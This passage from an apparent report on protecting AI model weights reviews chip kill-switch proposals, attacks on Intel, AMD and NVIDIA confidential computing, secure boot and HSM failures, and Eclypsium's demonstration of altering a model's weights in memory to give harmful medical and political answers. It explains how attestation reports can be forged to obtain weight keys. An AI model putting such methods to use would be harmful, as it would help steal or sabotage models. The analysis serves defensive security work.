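The bill lets the company choose the method of shutdown. Putting the switch in the chip is more controversial, and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, NVIDIA calls such switches a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

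A false alarm could be dangerous in a medical scanner or an air-traffic system, both of which NVIDIA lists among the machines that use its chips. But proposals for AI governance mostly concern data center accelerators, and a rule could exclude scanners.

A month later, Petrie (2025) offered the most direct technical answer in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each accelerator. Each circuit performs an essential task and has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops until it receives a new license, signed by an outside authority for that circuit alone. The lockout can therefore be undone by issuing new licenses. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an NVIDIA H100, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

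This answers only part of NVIDIA's objection. Thousands of circuits make the lock hard to remove, but they may all depend on the same authority, and if it loses its signing keys, the chips stop working permanently. Petrie treats this as a threat and recommends backing up the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each license. The backups revive the dilemma described above, because a thief who obtained the keys could unlock the chips.

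A lock that closes when no license arrives will close whether the cause is theft or a broken network cable. Petrie would make licenses last for days, to leave time for repairs or for delivering a license by hand, but this would also give a thief days to use the chips before the lock closed. Stolen weights would still run on chips without the lock.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill against chip smuggling, answer NVIDIA differently, saying that they don't want kill switches either. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that the bill would require companies to verify where chips are. One method locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, and could not switch the chip off. The group says the bill forbids kill switches, though the passage it quotes means only that they aren't required. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes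 a second phase in which the government would study tamper protection or slowing chips down, and could later require them. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the bill, but NVIDIA has some reason to wonder whether location checks might lead to further controls.

The objection that the location checks are infeasible is becoming weaker. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA staff said they could build the checks, although they did not put this in writing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that NVIDIA is more worried about losing the trust of overseas customers. Those customers have had some reason for concern since June 2026, when a US order cut off their access to Fable 5 in one evening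 without using any switch in a chip.

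## Whether enclaves hold against an attacker who can touch the machine

Attested release depends on signatures from chips, and the SL5 draft calls for the same signatures inside its guarded buildings. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could produce valid signatures for machines with no protection running, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD don't dispute the result, but they say their enclaves aren't meant to stop an attacker who can open the server. That answer may not satisfy customers who bought enclaves because they didn't trust whoever runs the building.

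### TEE.fail

A server's main memory sits on modules separate from the processor, so the processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to them. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, can capture this encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss as impractical outside a laboratory.

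Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building an attack device for under $1,000 with second-hand electronics, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They attacked servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5, the type of memory in today's cloud servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. In principle, this requirement offers little extra protection, because an enclave is supposed to protect its contents even from the operating system.

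The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. Someone watching the traffic can't read the values but can see when one repeats, and enough repetitions can reveal a secret. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel wanted the server version to cover a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, and gave up some of the protection to do so.

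Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestation reports. The machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning it had every available security fix. Intel has two enclave technologies, SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). Reports from both depend on the extracted key, which belongs to a small enclave that Intel wrote and signed. With the key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a computer running neither technology.

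Chuang and colleagues next tried their forged reports on software that relies on NVIDIA's accelerators. Dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, helps developers run programs inside TDX. The researchers ran two dstack applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, entirely outside any enclave. Both still passed NVIDIA's attestation check, because the researchers could present a report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own.

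The attack didn't require breaking NVIDIA's chip, since the accelerator's report was genuine. Normally, software inside the processor's enclave checks the accelerator. If that enclave is fake, the model's owner has no good evidence that the accelerator in the report is the one running the model.

Protecting Intel's attestation key better wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Secret Network, a blockchain system, keeps the same master key in the enclave of every computer that verifies its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key by attacking one computer's enclave, without using a stolen attestation key. A company that serves one model from a thousand machines has a similar weakness, because a thief needs the weights from only one of them.

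AMD's Zen 5 processors have a newer feature that stops the server's own software from seeing an enclave's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from tapping the wires. The researchers recovered signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the program, whereas on Intel machines the researchers had obtained the platform's own attestation key.

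Intel and AMD published notices on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level processor code it can update after sale, so the weakness will probably last as long as these chips stay in use.

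### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked secret

If a thief gets the key to one encrypted file of weights, the owner can encrypt other copies under a new key. But a thief with a stolen attestation key can pose as an approved machine and receive the new key too. Nobody can detect the theft from the forged reports, and the thief can keep receiving keys until someone learns of it and revokes the chip's certificate. A key service that encrypts the data key for the enclave named in the report doesn't prevent this, because the thief writes the report and can put their own public key in it.

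If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the stolen key can come from a server that the thief bought and worked on at home for months. Guards around the developer's data center wouldn't prevent this.

One remedy is to accept only particular chips that the developer knows to be in secure places. If each accepted chip independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has stolen its key, the chance that at least one key has been stolen is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent, for a list of 100 chips. For 10,000 chips it is about 63 percent. These illustrative figures understate the risk of an open list, since a thief can always add a compromised chip to it by buying one.

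An attestation protocol can also fail when the evidence is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for ordinary web connections. An attacker could show the customer evidence from a legitimate server and divert the encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

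Services that release keys for weights may use different protocols, so this result doesn't show that all of them are vulnerable. But attestation is much better at establishing which software is running than which machine is running it, and the owner of the weights needs to know both.

### From a $1,000 listener to a $159 switch

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had published shortly before. WireTap worked on older Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers obtained a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

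Another group, centered on KU Leuven in Belgium, built Battering RAM, a device that cost less than 50 euros. It also needs DDR4, but it interferes with memory traffic, whereas WireTap only reads it. The same group's 2024 attack, BadRAM, used about $10 of equipment against AMD's enclaves. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses. According to SecurityWeek, the chip makers did not appear concerned about Battering RAM because it requires physical access.

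DDR5 blocked the technique that Battering RAM used, which gave newer servers about a year of protection. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. Its parts cost $159, not counting labor or research, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

DDRop makes the memory silently ignore some of the processor's updates. The processor can verify that the data it reads back is properly encrypted, but it can't detect that the data is out of date. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read the private memory of a protected virtual machine and then restored that memory, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, and Intel's hardware signed a valid report for it, even though it could have contained any backdoor.

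The researchers demonstrated the attack on the victim's memory only with TDX's optional stronger mode turned off. That mode doesn't prevent the forged report, which is the greater danger where a key service releases weights based on such reports. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read it. DDRop also affects AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, but the forged reports were for TDX.

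| Attack | Protection attacked | Equipment | Main result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, on DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key | Out of scope |
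| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; a program's keys on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | $159 | Memory read and reports forged on TDX | Coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

All five attacks involve physical access to the server or its memory modules. They are harder than the cost of the equipment suggests. RAND limits an amateur, the weakest attacker on its scale, to a budget of $1,000. Nine researchers from three universities and Google worked on DDRop, and an amateur could not have developed it in several days. Repeating the attack is much easier because the DDRop team has published its circuit designs and software.

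Even in a guarded building, an intruder might finish installing a board within the five or fifteen minutes that the SL5 draft allows guards to respond. The rest of the DDRop attack runs from software, so the guards would have to find the board as well as the intruder. This is one reason to put a tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole server.

### Attacks that need no screwdriver

Researchers had been breaking enclaves for years before these devices appeared, often through software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) surveys the attacks on AMD. In 2019, a team showed that an attacker could load old, flawed firmware (the software built into a chip), extract the chip's permanent signing key, and forge reports that the firmware was current. Updates couldn't fix this because the key never changed. AMD redesigned the system for SEV-SNP so that each firmware version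 signs with a different key, and old firmware can't compute the keys of newer versions.

In 2021, a team including two of the same researchers disturbed the chip's power supply to get the secret from which those keys are derived. That attack required opening the case, but later ones, such as CacheWarp in 2024 and RMPocalypse in 2025, worked from the hypervisor, the software an operator uses to run other people's virtual machines. An enclave is supposed to be safe from the hypervisor, so AMD treated these as real defects and issued updates.

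Side channels, which reveal secrets through patterns such as timing, power use or repeated encrypted values, have also worked against AI models. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that used repeated encrypted values to recover the inputs to neural networks inside enclaves. Enclaves are supposed to protect these inputs, which are the customer's secrets, as well as the developer's weights.

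Shen and Qin's own attack targets AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used control of the server's software and firmware to obtain the root secret that the redesign was meant to protect. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. A key service that rejects outdated firmware wouldn't catch the forgeries, although it could refuse all Milan processors.

AMD published a security bulletin about the first step of the attack. It responded to the second step by saying that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must first exploit an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reply is weak because AMD gave each firmware version its own key to protect customers who insist on new versions from flaws in old ones. The older flaw is also in code permanently built into the chip, so an update can't remove it.

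Two more attacks on AMD came to wider attention in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor prevents SEV-SNP from setting up its protections properly. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how an operator's software can recover data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) treats both as threats from a dishonest cloud provider, but a remote intruder who took over the provider's hypervisor could carry out the same attacks.

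Intel's TDX has also had software flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) confirmed five, the worst of which let the hypervisor take complete control of a protected virtual machine while moving it between servers. The other four leaked confidential memory from Intel's trusted software. Intel supplied fixes between September and December 2025, before the details became public in February 2026. It then planned to update its attestation service so customers could check whether a machine had the fixes.

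Supporters of attested release would want the process to work roughly that way. A flaw in updatable software may last a few months for a customer who insists on current versions. Flaws in the memory encryption or in permanent code are much worse, because a fully updated machine can still be vulnerable.

### What outsiders could see of NVIDIA's design

The accelerator handles the weights for far longer than the processor does, but researchers know less about its protections. NVIDIA has published overviews and some of its driver code but keeps much of the rest secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how the protections work on the H100 by watching its components communicate and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

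The researchers identified six routes by which data passes between the processor's enclave and the accelerator. The encryption mostly covered the contents of messages but left some of the surrounding information exposed, such as the state of the command queues. An attacker on the host could follow some of the accelerator's activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop certain commands. The duration of large transfers also revealed something about their size. The researchers reported these defects to NVIDIA, but the defects are far from enough to expose the weights.

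Gu and colleagues could not examine the most important route for weights. Programs send data, including model weights, to the accelerator through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its chips. The parts of CUDA that do this are closed, so the researchers could only reason about how the protection ought to work. In their summary of the six routes, they marked the security of this one as unknown.

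They also tested how much of the accelerator's control area the host can still read when confidential computing is on. Of roughly 4.2 million positions, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. These may well be harmless settings that administrators need, but NVIDIA has published no complete account of what such positions do, and the researchers asked it to explain them.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) covered only one accelerator at a time, because the server used in the study did not support confidential mode across several accelerators, which a frontier model usually needs. The paper reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other accelerators. It says the Blackwell generation adds both kinds of encryption, but it did not test this because no cloud company offered Blackwell in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid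 later tested Blackwell but measured only its speed.

Unencrypted memory is less of a concern in an accelerator than in a server's main memory. The H100's memory chips are inside the same sealed package as the processor cores, so there is no slot for an interposer. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, at high risk of destroying the chip. NVIDIA treats such attacks as out of scope. A state laboratory with a supply of chips to practice on might accept that risk, but most attackers would find it easier to go through the server's main processor.

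NVIDIA's threat model therefore doesn't match those of its partners. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may have physical access to the host, tamper with the connections, and even unplug accelerators. But NVIDIA's protection depends on a processor enclave from Intel or AMD, and neither company promises to stop an attacker with an interposer.

### From these experiments to a stolen frontier model

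These teams extracted keys, read protected memory, forged reports, and ran a language model's front end outside its supposed enclave, but none of them stole the weights of a frontier model. Gu and colleagues also cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed AI models by watching unencrypted traffic inside the computer. Confidential computing makes this harder.

The claim that an attacker could use a forged report to steal weights is still an inference, though it requires fairly few steps. A key service that accepts the report will send the key. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights, but attested release is designed for the case where an attacker may already have them. The remaining protections are outside the enclave: a list of accepted chips, limits on which networks can reach the key service, or someone who notices that an unfamiliar machine has requested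 the key. Keeping the key service offline for especially risky models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise, would also help.

A thief could instead attack a server that already has the key. In NVIDIA's current design, the weights pass through the processor's enclave on their way to the accelerator, and De Meulemeester and colleagues read the memory of such an enclave. They did not test the attack on a terabyte of weights or on a monitored server. The thief would also still face any cap on outgoing traffic.

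These results are most worrying for a server that the attacker owns or can visit at leisure. They are much weaker evidence of risk to a developer's own guarded data center, where the attacker needs both physical access and control of the server's software, although an insider could have both.

### Who is responsible for the screwdriver

AMD and Intel argue that they never promised to stop physical attacks. The most direct version of this argument is in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology. It says that the design relies on whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically, and that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave such attacks out. This is a fair point about the product, since a customer who read the technical papers would have known that somebody else had to guard the machine.

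Many customers want enclaves to protect their data from the operator too. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the machines. Chuang and colleagues similarly complain that many services adopted server enclaves so that nobody would have to trust the operator, although Intel and AMD designed them for data centers whose operators provide the physical security. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation.

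The two sides disagree partly because they have different operators in mind. A large cloud company employs thousands of people who can log in to its machines and far fewer who can walk up to a particular rack. An enclave that shuts out the people who can log in is useful even if it can't stop those who can reach the rack. This argument for enclaves is much weaker for a server in a customer's own building, where the customer may control both the staff and physical access to the server.

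Defenders of enclaves answer that owners can choose where to put the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that an attacker who can't reach a machine can't install an interposer, so tightly guarded cloud data centers are much harder to attack. It proposes that organizations endorse the machines they run, which would give a verifier evidence about who runs the machine that produced a report, in addition to the chip maker's signature. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a host with no reason to cheat either party. It considers cloud companies natural candidates because they strictly control access to their data centers and often keep the locations secret.

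After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects started adding checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or lists of individually approved processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. These measures work well against a thief who buys a server and attacks it at home, which is probably the cheapest version of the attack.

They also bring back some of the need for trust that attestation was supposed to remove. The owner of the weights has to believe the cloud company about where a machine is and who can touch it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access as ways to get a device into a server. A guarded building offers some protection against the first two but very little against compelled access, since the guards would have to let the government's people in.

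The Claude machines that Amazon installs at customers' sites are harder to protect than those in an ordinary cloud data center, because the customer controls the building. A bank such as Akbank may have no interest in stealing Claude's weights, but it would struggle to keep out a determined intelligence service. These experiments were on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, so they don't show whether the same kind of attack would work on Amazon's own Nitro hardware, which it relies on instead.

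### Whether newer chips solve the problem

So far, newer processors have forced attackers to change their methods but mostly haven't stopped them. Battering RAM's method fails on DDR5, but DDRop found one that works. AMD's Zen 5 hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from an interposer, and Intel's notice covers its Xeon 6. TDX's stronger mode is worth turning on, although an attacker can still get past it with a forged attestation report.

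According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix would require Intel and AMD to change their memory encryption hardware so that repeated data no longer looks the same once encrypted. To stop DDRop, the processor would also need a way to recognize out-of-date data. Chuang and colleagues say doing this for very large memories still requires research.

Newer Blackwell accelerators encrypt the links between chips, protecting traffic that the H100 leaves exposed. This matters for any model that runs on several chips. However, a system with these accelerators still has the weaknesses of its host processor.

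AMD does sell physical protection in another part of its business. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries the company's November 12, 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant Versal chips. These are for security-critical computers built into other equipment, and they don't replace the processors in an AI server. The announcement suggests that AMD will build such protection when enough customers ask for it. Until server processors have it too, a developer who puts weights in somebody else's building must rely on guards or an enclosure around the machine for physical security.

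## Whether secure boot and hardware security modules can be trusted

Attestation and key release rely on two older mechanisms. An attestation report describes software that secure boot was supposed to check, and the key service that reads the report usually keeps its master key in a hardware security module (HSM). Both mechanisms were widely used well before anyone considered using them to protect AI models. As a result, many of their failures are public, including how long the repairs took.

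### An approved program with a known flaw

On ordinary PCs and servers, secure boot checks software against two lists in the machine's firmware. The first lists the software and signing certificates that the machine accepts. The second, the revocation list, identifies software that the machine must refuse even if the signature is valid. A signed program with a dangerous flaw stays usable until somebody adds it to the revocation list.

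BlackLotus is a bootkit, a malicious program that loads before the operating system. The security company ESET (2023) confirmed that it could bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines, and that criminals had been selling it for $5,000 since at least October 2022. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old files, so their signatures were still valid and BlackLotus simply included copies of them. Once installed, it could turn off Windows' disk encryption and antivirus software. The attacker first needed administrator rights or physical access, so BlackLotus was mainly a way to keep control of a machine and avoid detection.

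Its sellers boasted that revocation was impossible because the flaw affected hundreds of programs, according to ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2023). This was only a slight exaggeration. Microsoft released a fix for a related bypass in May 2023 but left it off by default. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains that in April 2024 the company stopped trying to list every flawed program and decided instead to revoke the certificate behind all its older boot managers, the programs that start Windows. This is more thorough but can leave a machine unable to start. In August 2026 Microsoft still had no date for making the revocation compulsory, though owners can turn it on themselves.

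The revocation list can also differ depending on where a manufacturer gets it. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), Matrosov and Pagani, who work for the firmware security vendor Binarly, compared Microsoft's list with the one published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard. The Forum's list lacked several entries, which left any manufacturer relying on it open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

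Rollback protection is a simpler defense. In the version Petrie and Aarne describe for AI accelerators, the device stores a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower number. Microsoft added a similar check to its boot manager in July 2024, again as an option.

BlackLotus attacks Windows, while most AI servers run Linux. But in 2025 Binarly found a flawed module signed with a different Microsoft key, which many machines trust because it also lets Linux start under secure boot. Blocking flawed programs is still much easier for a developer that manages its own servers than for Microsoft, which has to avoid breaking a wide variety of other people's computers. The developer can approve a handful of programs and revoke the rest the same day.

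Measured boot should help too, because an outdated boot program leaves a different fingerprint. The key service can then refuse the machine even though secure boot let the program run. Someone has to maintain the list of correct fingerprints, however. The security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that nobody built the infrastructure to do this at scale for the chips that record measured boot, so the chips could show what had started but not "whether what booted was good". It cites a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of respondents called checking attestations their top challenge. A laboratory with a few standard server designs is better placed than most companies to maintain the list.

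### Signing keys marked "do not trust"

The Platform Key is the master key of secure boot. Whoever holds its private half can change which software the machine accepts. AMI, a large firmware supplier, gave computer makers test keys to use during development. The keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but some makers shipped products with them still in place, a failure that Binarly named PKfail.

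The private half of one test key leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hardly anyone noticed until Binarly found it in January 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024). When Binarly published its findings in July 2024, about 10 percent of the firmware it had collected contained a test key. Binarly then offered a free scanning service, and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images uploaded to it, or about 8 percent, had an untrusted key. They came from machines including servers, cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. People chose what to upload, so this isn't a random sample, but the result is close to the earlier 10 percent.

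Only 230 of those images contained the key known to have leaked, which put the machines using them at immediate risk. The others relied on keys meant only for testing, but a thief would still have to find the matching private keys.

Publicity seems to have reduced the problem. Matrosov and Pagani reported a sharp drop in affected devices after the disclosure, and by May 2025 they had found none among that year's new products. Older affected machines remain vulnerable until their owners install corrected firmware.

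Some leaked keys are much harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware itself before secure boot begins, and manufacturers burn the fingerprint of the approved key into the hardware. This stops an attacker from substituting a different key, but it also stops the owner from replacing a leaked one, so the owner may have to replace the hardware. In April 2023 a ransomware gang broke into the computer maker MSI and later published its files, including four private Boot Guard keys that affected 116 MSI devices. An earlier leak exposed keys for 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding firmware that used leaked Boot Guard keys.

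Binarly also found a key marked "DO NOT TRUST" on some Supermicro servers, where it signs software for the management processor. Supermicro answered that the key hadn't leaked and that it guarded the key as carefully as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hadn't leaked but doubt that it was guarded as carefully, partly because the production certificate seems to come from an HSM and the certificate for the "DO NOT TRUST" key doesn't. The key was still there months later. For buyers of AI servers, this is a warning sign about how Supermicro handles keys, but not evidence of a break-in.

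### The example key in AMD's processors

AMD signs each microcode update, and its processors are supposed to reject any that AMD hasn't signed. Google's researchers found that they could make their own updates that the processors would accept, without stealing a key.

A digital signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file. AMD computed that fingerprint with a function that is safe only if its key is secret, but it used an example key printed in a NIST publication. Matrosov and Pagani describe how this let Google forge valid updates. Every part of the signature check worked as AMD had built it, and AMD's private signing key was never exposed.

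Exploiting a microcode vulnerability in AMD's Zen processors requires administrator rights on the server, but an enclave is supposed to protect data even from someone with those rights. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* quotes AMD as saying the result is "loss of confidentiality and integrity" for a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. An intruder who took over a cloud provider's server could therefore have reached model weights in the processor's enclave without opening the case.

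Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later, according to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*. Google and AMD announced the flaw in February 2025, after the computer maker Asus had revealed it by mistake. They withheld the technical details for another month to give customers time to update, according to The Hacker News (2025). The full fix took longer to reach some machines. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists five generations of AMD processors as affected, Zen 1 to Zen 5, and explains that the complete fix is a firmware upgrade that comes through each computer's manufacturer.

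AMD helpfully made the fix visible in attestation reports, so a key service can refuse any server that lacks it. A developer with a strict policy could have closed the vulnerability for its own weights as soon as its servers had the update. But verifiers aren't always strict. In 2022, researchers found Intel machines with known flaws that still counted as trusted months after disclosure, according to Unmitigated Risk.

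Microcode attacks can also expose keys that an update can't replace. In March 2026, according to the same blog, the researcher Mark Ermolov used control of the microcode in an Intel Gemini Lake chip to extract a root key for SGX. The key is fixed in the hardware, so Intel can't patch it. Gemini Lake is a line of cheap PC processors, so the attack is little direct evidence about servers.

### Changing a model after the checks have passed

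Secure boot and attestation check software as it loads. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on what can happen afterwards, when the weights are in memory and the model is running. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), presents the work as a partnership with NVIDIA.

Eclypsium researchers tampered with models from below the operating system. In one demonstration, they remotely altered a model's weights, which raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that each attack could take less than a minute without users noticing. Eclypsium briefed the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and two independent hardware experts endorsed its findings.

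Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the model that passed verification and the one producing answers. According to Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), any component with enough privileges can change the weights or the model's instructions once they are in memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. He also quotes a subtler example from the report, a slightly altered coding model that starts to recommend unsafe software components.

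Eclypsium sells products that look for this kind of tampering, so it has a reason to stress the danger. In response to the joint work, an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium says the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA.

Both companies could be right if the demonstrations ran without the protections NVIDIA had in mind. Petrie and Aarne mention that NVIDIA normally allows devices from other manufacturers to access an accelerator's memory directly, and that its confidential computing mode blocks this. If NVIDIA meant that protection, the episode supports turning on confidential computing, and the enclave in the main processor is again the weak point.

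Attackers can get into a server below the operating system in several ways. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in management processors from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and other makers. It counted 86,000 of these processors reachable from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes critical flaws that runZero disclosed in September in OpenBMC, open-source software for such processors. A competent laboratory wouldn't leave its management processors open to the internet, but an intruder already on its internal network might reach them.

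Eclypsium demonstrated sabotage but not theft. A component that can rewrite weights in memory can probably also read them, but a thief would then have to get the data out past any cap on outgoing traffic. The cap wouldn't stop a saboteur, because changing a small part of a model requires sending very little data in and none out.

### Two HSMs that researchers opened through their software

HSMs are meant to be the most secure part of this system. The IBM 4758, released in the late 1990s, had an enclosure that erased the keys when somebody tampered with it, and its hardware held the highest rating under the US federal standard of the time.

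In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without touching the enclosure. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes the attack. The card was running IBM's banking software, which accepts commands to create, combine and export keys. Each command was legitimate, but an insider could use them together in a way IBM hadn't foreseen. The federal rating covered the hardware and its basic code, but not the banking software.

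In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency, gave a talk about an HSM from a major manufacturer they did not name. The talk, *Everybody Be Cool, This Is a Robbery!*, described flaws in the software that handles requests from other computers. They also found a mistake in how the HSM checked signatures on its own updates. Google later found a similar mistake in AMD's processors.

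| | IBM 4758, 2001 | Unnamed manufacturer's HSM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An insider with permission to enter part of a key, for about 20 minutes | A connection to the HSM, without a password |
| Equipment | A $995 circuit board and about two days of computing | Software only |
| Result | Keys that banks used to protect transactions | All the secrets in the device, and a backdoor that survived updates |
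| Response | IBM corrected the software in early 2002 | The manufacturer released corrected firmware |

Both attacks went through the software, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect, and better sensors wouldn't have helped. The attacks therefore weaken the case for destructive fail-safes as well as the case for key release.

Both manufacturers fixed the flaws. Two published breaks don't show how often HSMs fail, because most owners never let researchers attack their devices, and a criminal or intelligence service that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. The two cases do suggest that the commands an HSM accepts deserve as much scrutiny as its physical protections. A key service for model weights could use an HSM that accepts only a few commands, and require at least two employees to authorize the sensitive ones.

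RAND's proposal to build HSM-like devices for machine learning faces the same difficulty. A device that runs an entire model needs far more software than one that decrypts a 32-byte key, so it gives an attacker many more places to look for a mistake.

### If the signatures themselves can be forged

Everything described so far assumes that the mathematics of digital signatures is sound. The attackers stole a private key, found a flaw in signed software or exploited a badly built check. Someone who could forge signatures without the private key wouldn't need to do any of this. They could sign their own firmware as the manufacturer, or an attestation report for a machine that doesn't exist.

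On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both have moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

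The effect on attestation is therefore unknown. The weaknesses might concern signatures, encryption, or a method that chip makers don't use. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common standard for both signatures and encryption. This is only partly reassuring, because Intel and AMD processors sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve signatures instead.

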